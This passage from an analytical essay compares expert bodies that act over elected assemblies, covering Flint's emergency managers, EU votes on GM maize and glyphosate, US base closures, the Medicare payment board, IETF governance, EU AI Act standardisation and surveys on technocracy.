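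*State appointed managers are no better than local officials* (Singla, Spreen and Shumberger, 2023) compared eight takeovers in Michigan and Pennsylvania with 40 municipalities that had similar financial crises in states without takeover laws. The managers balanced budgets better, mostly by cutting spending. But several long-term measures of financial health got worse, largely because the managers sold or privatized public assets, and overall the cities ended up no better off than the comparison municipalities. With only eight takeovers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it gives little support to the main argument for the law, that a manager who doesn't have to fear voters will repair a city's finances.

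Hughes and Kopec studied water service by searching local news from the eleven Michigan cities that had been under state control since 1990 and from ten others in financial distress. Rising water rates, shutoffs and attempts to privatize the system were more common in the cities with managers. News reports are an uneven source because state takeovers attract journalists. The study also did not measure whether the water was safe.

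The way the state chose cities also complicates comparisons between those with managers and those without. Only five of the eleven cities with the worst finances had been under a manager. According to *Municipal Takeovers*, low household income, dependence on state money and the share of Black residents predicted a takeover better than most financial measures. ProPublica reports that 56 per cent of Michigan's Black residents had lived under state oversight by 2017. Differences between the two groups may therefore partly reflect poverty, but residents who were already poor were also the most likely to lose their local vote.

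### Reform and the courts

The Task Force wanted managers to have better access to health experts, and residents and local officials to have a right to appeal managers' decisions. *Flint Panel Suggests Overhauling Michigan EM law*, in The Bond Buyer, describes a later proposal to replace the single manager with a financial expert, an expert in local government and an ombudsman. It would also have required approval from both experts and local voters before a manager changed a city's water source. In 2014 those experts would probably have been the same department that misread the rules. The requirement could also have delayed the return to Detroit's water, since that was a change of source too. A right of appeal would have been more useful in March 2015, provided that the person hearing the appeal did not rely only on the department.

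Michigan's emergency manager law was still in place in 2022. In a survey reported by Route Fifty's *Why Michigan's Emergency Manager Law Is Preemption on Steroids* (2017), 43 per cent of the state's local leaders supported the law and 26 per cent opposed it. Among leaders in the largest places, support reached 61 per cent.

Flint's residents could not vote out the managers, so they turned to the courts. They won the settlement, and a negligence suit against the EPA was still going forward in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Can't Shake Most Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis* (2025). Prosecutors brought 42 criminal charges against nine officials, including Snyder, but judges dismissed them all after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the single judge who had issued the indictments lacked the authority to do so. In August 2026, the Michigan Department of Attorney General's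 *AG Nessel Releases Flint Water Crisis Report* (2026) announced a 105-page account of the investigation. By then the city had replaced all its known lead service lines. In *Dana Nessel report defends failed Flint water case. Others unready to forgive* (House, 2026), some people in Flint said the account contained little that was new to them.

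## Expert proposals that stand unless an assembly blocks them

Flint's council voted to stop using river water, but its vote had no legal force. Some other assemblies can block an expert proposal if enough members vote against it, often before a deadline. Otherwise, the proposal takes effect. A minister with a reserve power over a central bank can act with the cabinet's approval, but an assembly needs many members to agree to block a proposal, and abstentions and delays make the proposal more likely to take effect.

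The European Union approves genetically modified crops and pesticides this way. The US Congress has used a similar rule to close military bases, and tried to use one to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

### How a stalemate becomes an approval

Other genetically modified crops and pesticides now go through the same committee votes as the soybean MON 94637. For a pesticide, national authorities first draft an assessment, which EFSA then reviews. Approving or rejecting the Commission's draft requires the votes of 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. That means at least 15 of the 27 countries, as Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November* explains.

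Four or more governments with just over 35 per cent of the population can therefore prevent a result either way by abstaining. Germany and France together have about a third of the population. A critic of the system told DW that "an abstention is a yes vote" when it takes a qualified majority to stop something.

The 2011 regulation lets the Commission choose whether to adopt its draft after a second stalemate, but the laws on particular products leave it less freedom. In a dispute over another maize, the European Commission (2019) told Parliament that the EU's law on genetically modified food obliged it to act once EFSA had given its opinion. A Verfassungsblog article (2017) argues that the Commission must make a decision but need not approve the product, and that it may change a draft that too few governments support. This reading seems better, since a duty to approve would make the committee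 votes pointless whenever governments were divided.

### Nineteen governments against maize 1507

In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer sought approval for European farmers to grow maize 1507, which produces its own insecticide. EFSA issued six favourable opinions, although its scientists pointed out a risk to butterflies and moths, according to Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014). National experts reached no decision in 2009, and the Commission took no further action. Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission should have sent its proposal to the Council, where national ministers vote.

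The European Parliament called on the ministers to reject the maize in January 2014, Farming News' *Stalemate in EU Council vote on GM maize* reports. They voted on 11 February. Because the application was so old, an earlier procedure applied, in which each country had a fixed number of votes:

| Position | Governments | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 19 | 210 |
| Abstained | 4 | 65 |
| In favour | 5 | 77 |
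| Needed to approve or to reject | | 260 of 352 |

The opponents had 60 per cent of the votes and needed 74 per cent, which left them 50 votes short. The abstainers were Germany, with 29 votes, and Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic, with 12 each. Blocking the maize would have taken Germany and at least two of the others. The German coalition was divided. Its environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, opposed the crop and regretted that the government had no common position, according to DW's *EU allows corn called TC1507*.

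The critic who spoke to DW also claimed that the 19 governments could have blocked the maize under the newer rules. That appears wrong, because their countries had only about 53 per cent of the EU's population. As with the soybean, a rule requiring a qualified majority in favour would have blocked the maize.

Evangelos Venizelos, the Greek minister chairing the meeting, said there was an "overwhelming political majority" against the proposal, but not a legal one. Hungary read out a 1999 declaration in which the Commission had promised to avoid opposing the predominant view in the Council on sensitive matters. Tonio Borg, the health commissioner, replied that the declaration was not binding and that the Commission had no choice but to authorise the crop.

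The Commission did not authorise the maize. Twelve ministers wrote to Borg asking him to withdraw the proposal, and the Greens in Parliament threatened a motion of censure, according to European Sources Online's *EU set to grow more GM maize despite strong opposition*. In 2016 the Commission brought the maize back to the governments, and Parliament objected again. In its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 6 October 2016*, the Commission replied that it had followed every step of the procedure and had no reason to withdraw its draft. Governments voted twice in early 2017, the second time in March, without reaching a qualified majority, according to DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017).

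That December the Commission renewed its permission to sell maize 1507 as food and feed. The decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2452* (2017), mentions that Pioneer's application to grow the crop was still pending after sixteen years. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of modified crops, describes the older maize MON810 as the only transgenic plant that the EU allows farmers to grow. It also complains that the Commission can authorise imports within six months of receiving EFSA's opinion. The Commission evidently decides much faster on imports than on cultivation.

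Experts did not overrule governments on the cultivation of maize 1507, although it is often cited as a case where they did. Even an approval by default has to be signed, and the European Commission was unwilling to sign this one against the opposition of 19 governments. We don't know whether the delay protected any butterflies, because the crop was never grown widely enough in Europe to find out.

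### Letting countries opt out

At the 2014 debate, ministers welcomed a 2010 Commission proposal to let each country ban crops the EU had authorised. The proposal became law in 2015. A government may ban cultivation on its territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, but it may not contradict EFSA's risk assessment. By October of that year, 17 countries and four regions had opted out.

The right to opt out gave a government less reason to oppose approval for other countries. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania voted against maize 1507 in 2014 but were among the eight countries that supported modified maize in January 2017, when 13 voted against and seven abstained, according to GMWatch. All but Romania had opted out between the two votes. But Sweden moved in the opposite direction, and several of these countries had also changed governments, so the new law may not explain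 the shift.

In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar right to ban modified food and feed, but the proposal never became law. Such a ban would interfere directly with the EU's single market by blocking the sale of food that is legal in other member states. A national ban on growing a crop mainly affects that country's farmers, although pollen can cross borders.

### Glyphosate

The weedkiller glyphosate is the best-known pesticide to pass through this procedure. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic. That agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while EFSA assesses the risk at likely levels of exposure. EFSA's review for the latest renewal identified no critical area of concern, according to EUbusiness.

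In 2022, EU governments failed to reach a qualified majority on a one-year extension of glyphosate's authorisation, and the Commission adopted it, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports. They failed twice more, in October and November 2023, on a ten-year renewal. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg as opposed, and Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands as abstaining. The five abstaining countries have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could have reached the 65 per cent needed for a qualified majority, however the others voted.

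The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval on 29 November 2023, about two and a half years after national authorities had submitted their draft assessment. It banned the use of glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest and required measures to protect other organisms (European Commission, 2023). This was not much of an override, since only three governments opposed the renewal and the larger governments preferred to leave the decision to someone else.

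Opponents have had more success in court. In *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), the General Court ruled for the foundation in a case about the 2022 extension. The foundation sued again in September 2026, claiming in a press release carried by APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026) that the Commission was refusing to carry out the judgment. Another group has challenged the ten-year renewal itself. The court heard that case in April 2026 and had not ruled by the end of October, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

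The Commission does not always side with EFSA. In 2021 it renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, although EFSA had identified critical concerns. National governments had supported the renewal, so EFSA's warning could then take effect only through a court case. PAN Europe, the campaign group behind the case, reports in *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* that the EU's highest court later ruled against the renewal.

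### The reform that nobody agreed on

The Commission disliked having to decide when governments could not. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told Parliament in 2016 that forcing it to do so on glyphosate was "not democracy" (European Commission, *Working of Committees during 2016*, 2017). In 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal stage: leaving abstentions out of the vote count, holding a second appeal among ministers, asking the Council for a non-binding opinion, and publishing how each country voted.

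Leaving out abstentions would have mattered most. Among the 24 countries that took a side on maize 1507, the 19 opponents had about 68 per cent of the population, enough to reject the proposal under the 55 and 65 per cent rule. On glyphosate in 2023, supporters had over 90 per cent of the population of the countries that took a side, so the proposal would have passed. The reform would have produced a clear result in both cases and would not have consistently favoured the experts or their opponents.

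The Council's lawyers objected to giving the Council a role, because they read the EU treaty as reserving control over such decisions to the member states individually. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, since no agreement was in sight. Its formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), also covers the proposed opt-out for food and feed.

*The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (European Law Blog, 2025) argues that the Commission mainly wanted to shift the blame for unpopular decisions. It proposes letting either Parliament or the Council veto a draft when governments are deadlocked, as both already can for some other Commission rules. To veto those rules, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, now 361 of 720. At that threshold, the 412 votes against soybean MON 94637 would have been enough to stop it.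 Such a veto would give citizens' representatives a real say, but judging by Parliament's recent objections, it might also end most new imports of genetically modified crops, whatever EFSA found.

A more recent dispute is about whether governments should keep voting on pesticides after approving them. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (2026) reports that in September 2026 member governments opposed approvals with no time limit, though they supported relaxing some other rules. If an approval never expired, governments would no longer vote on it regularly, and opponents would have to persuade the Commission to reopen the case.

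### Closing bases by the list

In the United States, the Pentagon closed many military bases in the 1960s and 1970s, until Congress passed a law in 1977 that required long studies before any large closure. Opponents could challenge the studies in court, and major closures nearly stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). Most members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases, but few wanted to lose one in their own state or district.

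In 1988 Congress gave an independent commission the job of choosing which military bases to close, and authorised further rounds in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In the later rounds the defense secretary drew up a list of closures, and the commission checked it against published criteria and could amend it. The president then had to accept the whole list or send it back. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

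Congress had to reject a list by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Since he had just approved the list, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of both houses. They did get a vote, because the law set deadlines that prevented committees from stalling a resolution. Congress never rejected a list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so.

The ban on amendments was important because it stopped members from removing bases from the list one at a time. Suppose closing 40 bases saves each of the 435 congressional districts $4 million, while each district with a base on the list loses $30 million. The other 395 districts gain from the whole list, so their representatives should support it. But if amendments were allowed, saving one base would cost each other district only $100,000, and the 40 representatives with bases on the list could trade favours with their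 colleagues until few bases remained on it.

Lockwood (2002), in *Military Base Closures*, counts 451 installations closed or realigned in the first four rounds, including 97 major bases. The Pentagon put the net savings at about $15.5 billion. Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, reports that each round reduced the value of the Pentagon's infrastructure by 5 per cent on average.

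It is less certain how much money the closures saved. By 2020 the Pentagon had spent $64.5 billion on the five rounds, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated, partly because it had to clean up polluted land. It still claims savings of $12 billion a year, but government auditors found in 2022 that it lacked complete records to support this figure. The 2005 round put military value ahead of savings, and its commission concluded that the Pentagon had "vastly overestimated" the savings.

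The 2005 round took about ten years from authorisation to completion, although the commission typically had only four months to deliberate. The Pentagon asked for another round with each budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time.

### A board without members

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, applied a similar device to Medicare by creating an Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 experts, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a set target, the board had to propose cuts. The health secretary would carry them out on 15 August unless Congress had passed another plan that saved at least as much. The Senate could waive this savings requirement only by a three-fifths vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent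 Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017).

The process would have taken three years from the actuary's finding to the cuts, but it never began. In 2017 the actuary's projections implied average spending growth of about 2.2 per cent a year, below the target of about 2.9 per cent. Nobody had nominated any members to the board because there was nothing for them to do. An empty board would not have prevented cuts, though, because the law then required the health secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, to propose them, using the power that Congress had meant for independent experts.

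The board could not ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, so most of its cuts would have fallen on the people and companies that Medicare pays. Hospitals were exempt until 2020. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA, 2018) complained that doctors would bear a disproportionate share. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes opposition from the medical sector as almost universal.

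House members also resisted the board. From 2013, they began each new Congress by suspending the act's special procedures for the board's proposals. They could do this by a simple vote because each chamber controls its own rules, which suggests that the limits on Congress were weaker than they looked. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and repeal became law in February 2018, eight years after the board's creation.

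### Why Congress kept one and abolished the other

| Procedure | What blocking it took | Time taken | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize 1507 | 260 of 352 votes in 2014; 55% of states with 65% of the population in 2017 | Over 16 years without a decision on cultivation | Safety, mainly of wildlife | Not authorised for cultivation by the end of 2017 |
| Glyphosate renewal, 2023 | 55% of states with 65% of the population | About two and a half years from draft assessment | Safety of people and wildlife | Renewed for ten years |
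| Base closures | A joint resolution against the whole list within 45 days | About ten years for the 2005 round | Cost and military value | All five lists took effect |
| Medicare board | A law with equal savings by 15 August, or three-fifths of the Senate to waive the requirement | Three years on paper | Cost | Repealed unused |

Both American schemes were meant to protect unpopular savings from lobbying, and neither dealt directly with public safety. One explanation for their different fates is the number of losers. Base closures hurt a limited number of districts, whose representatives did not know they were affected until the list appeared. Doctors work in every district, and they knew from the start that the board's cuts would fall on them.

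Each base commission also disbanded after its work, and Congress had to choose whether to authorise the next. The Medicare board was permanent. Its law gave Congress a special procedure for ending it, but only if a member introduced the resolution by 1 February 2017. Members could accept a short loss of control over bases more easily than an indefinite one over Medicare payments.

Partisanship only partly explains the opposition to the board. The Affordable Care Act passed without Republican votes, and Republicans led the campaign against the board, but Democrats also voted to repeal the board, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced his own bill to abolish it.

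The board also had little to offer in return. Before the act passed, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the board to save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, about 0.4 per cent of Medicare spending. It saved nothing in those years because the trigger was never reached. By contrast, the first base closures had produced visible results before Congress authorised more. When the 2005 round cost more than planned, Congress stopped authorising them. The base commissions may therefore have continued for four rounds after the first mainly because Congress could refuse to authorise another.

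## Standards bodies: boards that bypass their own consensus process

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the dimensions of a plug or a method for testing toys for lead, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. The members of a standards body often have a simpler check on their board than Congress had on the base commissions, because they decide whether to build to the standard.

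Most standards bodies follow roughly the same process. Volunteers, many of them employed by companies with an interest in the result, draft the text in working groups, circulate it, answer comments and revise it until no serious opposition remains. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, and does not require unanimity. The draft then goes out for wider comment, and the members vote on it one or more times. A board above the committees approves new projects, sets deadlines and settles procedural disputes, but normally leaves the technical content alone. The members are an assembly only in a loose sense, since the public did not elect them.

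### The internet's engineers reject their board's choice

By 1991 the internet was running short of addresses. Its basic protocol, IP, gave each machine a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. But organisations received them in large blocks, and engineers expected the most popular block size to run out within a few years.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, is open to anyone who turns up or joins a mailing list. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a council of about a dozen senior engineers, sat above it and had the final say on standards. The board's chair appointed new members with the agreement of the others. The IETF's steering group wanted working groups to develop competing replacements for IP before anyone chose between them. After meeting in Kobe, Japan, in June 1992, the board decided not to wait. It proposed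 to base the next version of IP on CLNP, a protocol with much longer addresses that ISO had already standardised and some manufacturers had built into their equipment.

Many engineers disliked both the board's choice of CLNP and the way the board had made it. CLNP belonged to a rival family of network standards that governments favoured, and the engineers feared that ISO would control any later changes. They protested on mailing lists and at the IETF's meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July, and the board withdrew its proposal. David Clark of MIT, a former chair of the board, told the meeting that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

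The board had formal authority to choose CLNP, but engineers could refuse to write the software. Suffolk County had similar power over the Shoreham nuclear plant because it could refuse to plan evacuations, though it took longer to win than the engineers, who needed only weeks.

They then changed the rules to give the steering group final approval of standards, leaving the board to advise on architecture and hear appeals. A nominating committee now picks the members of both. The organisers draw its voting members by lot from volunteers who attend meetings regularly, and a later rule allows no more than two from the same employer.

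The IETF settled on a design in 1994 and published the first specification of the new protocol, IPv6, in December 1995. The board had less reason to hurry than it seemed, because engineers found ways to hand out addresses in smaller blocks and to let many machines share one address. The central registry did not give out its last large blocks until 2011. Even now, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6. CLNP might have spread faster, but it would have faced the same obstacle, since a network's owner gains little by switching before everyone else does.

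### What rough consensus means

In an IETF working group, the chair decides whether rough consensus exists. Under the organisation's 1998 guidelines, 51 per cent support is not enough and 99 per cent is more than enough, but they set no threshold in between. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that counting supporters is not enough because the chair has to judge whether the group has understood and answered each objection, even if it has not accepted it. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may therefore lack rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody can answer. Rough consensus may also exist with only five in favour, if the hundred people against came only to support their employer and have no argument of their own. Chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly where the objections are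 without producing a count that could be mistaken for a vote.

Resnick's hundred recruits are plausible. Many American states adopt the electrical code of the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. Before the association's 1980 annual meeting, one of its expert panels approved plastic tubing for electric wires inside buildings. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at the meeting, and the members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the companies. The board might have served the public better by overriding its members, since the expert panel had considered the evidence and the recruits had come to vote as instructed.

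Rough consensus protects a group against being packed with one side's supporters, but it gives the chair a lot of power and can be slow. It also works best when people can test the result. Engineers can run two versions of a protocol to see which one fails, but they can't test a standard for fairness in hiring software that way.

### How a private standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only the essential requirements and left the details to standards. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does the same for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For example, it requires suitable accuracy and human oversight but leaves the methods for measuring accuracy and arranging oversight to standards.

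The European Commission described the steps in a reply to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026. While a standards body drafts a standard the Commission has requested, Commission officials may attend its meetings as non-voting observers. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance applies only after that. The Commission has chosen to have its own staff check the AI standards instead of outside consultants.

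A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies, but this usually costs more and is less certain to succeed. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) concludes that such standards are often compulsory in practice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a dispute over stone from an Irish quarry, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

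Elected politicians have little control over the content of standards. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has published its reference, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw that reference, much as it can authorise a genetically modified soybean after Parliament has objected.

This matters more for AI than for plugs. Gornet found that many choices about values are left to the technical standards at the end of the process, such as how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men. Dahl found moral choices of this kind hidden inside technical decisions. Gornet thinks the standards bodies avoid making them by keeping their texts general, which leaves companies with little more guidance than the law already gave them.

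### The decision of October 2025

The AI standards come from a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021 by two private associations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The associations' members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and some of their neighbours.

The committee soon fell behind schedule. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but it later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the high-risk rules were due to apply. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, attributes the delay to the technical novelty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The revision of the EU's cement standard has taken even longer,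 more than a decade, according to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith.

On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC froze new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's request. Further measures followed at a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) and the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, describe two changes. A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national members approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the final formal vote.

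| Stage | Usual procedure | Procedure after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | An open working group writes and agrees the text | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and the working group receives it for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment through a national standards body, and the national members vote | The same |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee deals with them before the final text | If the vote is positive and the formal vote is skipped, they wait for the next version |
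| Formal vote | The national members accept or reject the final text | None, if the enquiry vote was positive |

The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, so that companies could use them to comply with the AI Act. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They had consulted the EU institutions and the four organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and they stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

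Under the usual procedure, a national body that likes a draft but wants one clause fixed can vote yes at the enquiry and still vote no later if the committee ignores its comment. Without the second vote, a yes at the enquiry may be final. The body then has to either reject a draft it mostly supports or trust the committee to fix the clause in the next version, while companies are already following the first version.

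It is debatable whether this was an override. The technical boards consist mainly of delegates from the national members, so in a sense the members gave up their own last vote. The working-group experts lost control of six drafts without agreeing to it, but only some of the experts are known to have objected. That makes the decision a milder case than Kobe, where a board tried to choose the technology itself.

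### The objections

The ETUC newsletter reported in November that some of the committee's experts were concerned about the measures, and that the committee's chair had written an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. The newsletter is not an official statement of the unions' position, and ETUC was in an awkward position in the dispute because it leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and is one of the four organisations the boards said they had consulted. The measures disadvantage a union with only one or two experts. It can't follow every meeting, so it depends on written comments late in the process, and those comments may now have to wait for the next version.

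Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, accused the boards of abandoning consensus under pressure from the Commission and handing the work to a smaller and less accountable group. He reported that the main international committee on AI standards had responded by pausing its joint work with the Europeans. He also warned that standards written without an open process could break World Trade Organization guidelines on trade barriers.

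Brown exaggerates when he says that the boards abandoned consensus, because they kept the enquiry and its vote. The break with the international committee wasn't complete either, since the December issue of the ETUC newsletter still listed a joint project on classifying AI methods. But his complaint about pressure has some support. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told a campaign group that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. Yet by its own later account it urged them to deal with the delay, and its officials backed the boards' decisions at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

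Brown would prefer that Europe use existing international standards. The Commission had considered doing so for quality management but found the ISO standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed from the AI Act's. A company can manage risks to its own business well and still harm the people its software evaluates. The Commission seems right on this point, but that does not mean every European standard needs to differ from the international one.

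### One standard, and a later deadline

The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. By early December, apparently no other standard had reached that stage. The secretariat had listed five foundational standards; the other four cover trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

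CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as requirements and guidance for a quality management system, for providers of AI in any sector. Companies still had no harmonised standard for how accurate a system must be or how a person should supervise it. The first part of the trustworthiness framework, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was due to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows it still in draft that July. The cybersecurity standard was also still in draft, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The Commission had sent an earlier version back for improvement, and the drafters had rewritten it.

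The working group agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, and the standard reached the public enquiry by the normal route, so the drafting group does not deserve the credit for it. Skipping the formal vote could have saved some time at the end, but nearly six months still passed between the close of the enquiry on 22 January and the standard's adoption.

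Other drafts may have gained more. The group working on risk management had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. At fifteen minutes each, these would take 100 hours, or about six months of weekly four-hour meetings. A small group could settle them much faster, but each came from someone who thought the text was wrong. The working group had already saved time on the main text by putting aside contributions for a catalogue of risks, and it planned to return to them in 2026.

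On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. This would have let a private committee's pace influence when a law took effect, and given any company that disliked the law a reason to work slowly on the standards. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

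The boards could not have counted on the postponement in October. But it added 16 months for the first group of duties and a year for the second, far longer than a formal vote takes. The urgency had been a matter of choice, as it partly was in 1992, but this time legislators removed it by changing a date. Speed still has some value because companies need time to adapt to a standard before the duties begin. The measures would be easier to justify now if the boards restored the formal vote for the remaining drafts.

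### Whom the committee represents

If companies dominate a standards committee, bypassing its consensus may do the public little harm. Gornet says large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards bodies and have significant influence there. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that about 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. In its reply, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

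Both figures could be correct. They come from different counts, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The figures also depend on how one classes independent consultants, whose clients may be technology companies. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

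A head count is also a poor measure of influence. In Gornet's interviews with members of JTC 21, experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, amounts a large technology company could match with a few salaries.

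But civil society has some influence in the committee. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC took part from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The Commission also has a reasonable defence of industry's role, which is that companies know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, it would have to exclude the firms that build AI.

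That is a good reason to include companies, but it does not make the committee representative. The committee has output legitimacy if its standards work, and some throughput legitimacy from open enquiries and written answers to comments. Its input legitimacy is weak, since the people a hiring system rejects have no vote and mostly don't know the committee exists. The October measures weakened the procedure, which was the committee's best basis for claiming to act for anyone beyond its members. A small group of experts would need more outside scrutiny to make up for the weaker procedure.

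Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September into the Commission's conduct, because her office has no authority over private standards bodies. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the court's 2024 ruling had left open whether the public also has an interest in seeing such documents.

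On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. Publishing affiliations would be an easy first step. It would show which companies' employees had finished the six delayed drafts, though it would not change who can afford to attend.

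## Surveys on whether the public accepts rule by experts

An expert body that overrules an assembly may claim public support. Surveys can test this claim, but most measure attitudes toward experts in general, not toward experts who act over an assembly's objections.

### Experts or government

The European Values Survey asks people to rate several ways of governing their country, including having "experts, not government, make decisions" according to what the experts think is best. In *Technocratic attitudes*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) analysed the 2008 answers of 26,227 people in the 27 countries then in the EU. Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024) point out in *Beyond parliamentarism* that more than half of respondents in 19 of these countries approved of the idea. Approval was highest in Central and Eastern Europe and lowest in Denmark, Sweden, Cyprus and Greece.

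People who trusted their government, parliament and parties had about half the odds of favouring experts that distrustful people had. If half of a distrustful group favoured experts, for example, about a third of a similar but trusting group would. The odds were 2.75 times as high in formerly communist countries as elsewhere. Bertsou and Pastorella suggest that one-party rule, and the weak parties that followed it, had put people there off politicians. Nostalgia for communism seems a less likely explanation, because older people in those countries were no keener on experts than younger ones.

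Much of this support therefore looks like dissatisfaction with politicians, which could fade if a better government took office, so it is a poor basis for giving experts permanent power. The question is also vague. Respondents may have been thinking of central bankers, civil servants or non-party ministers, and the alternative they rejected was "government" rather than parliament.

### Separating who decides from what is decided

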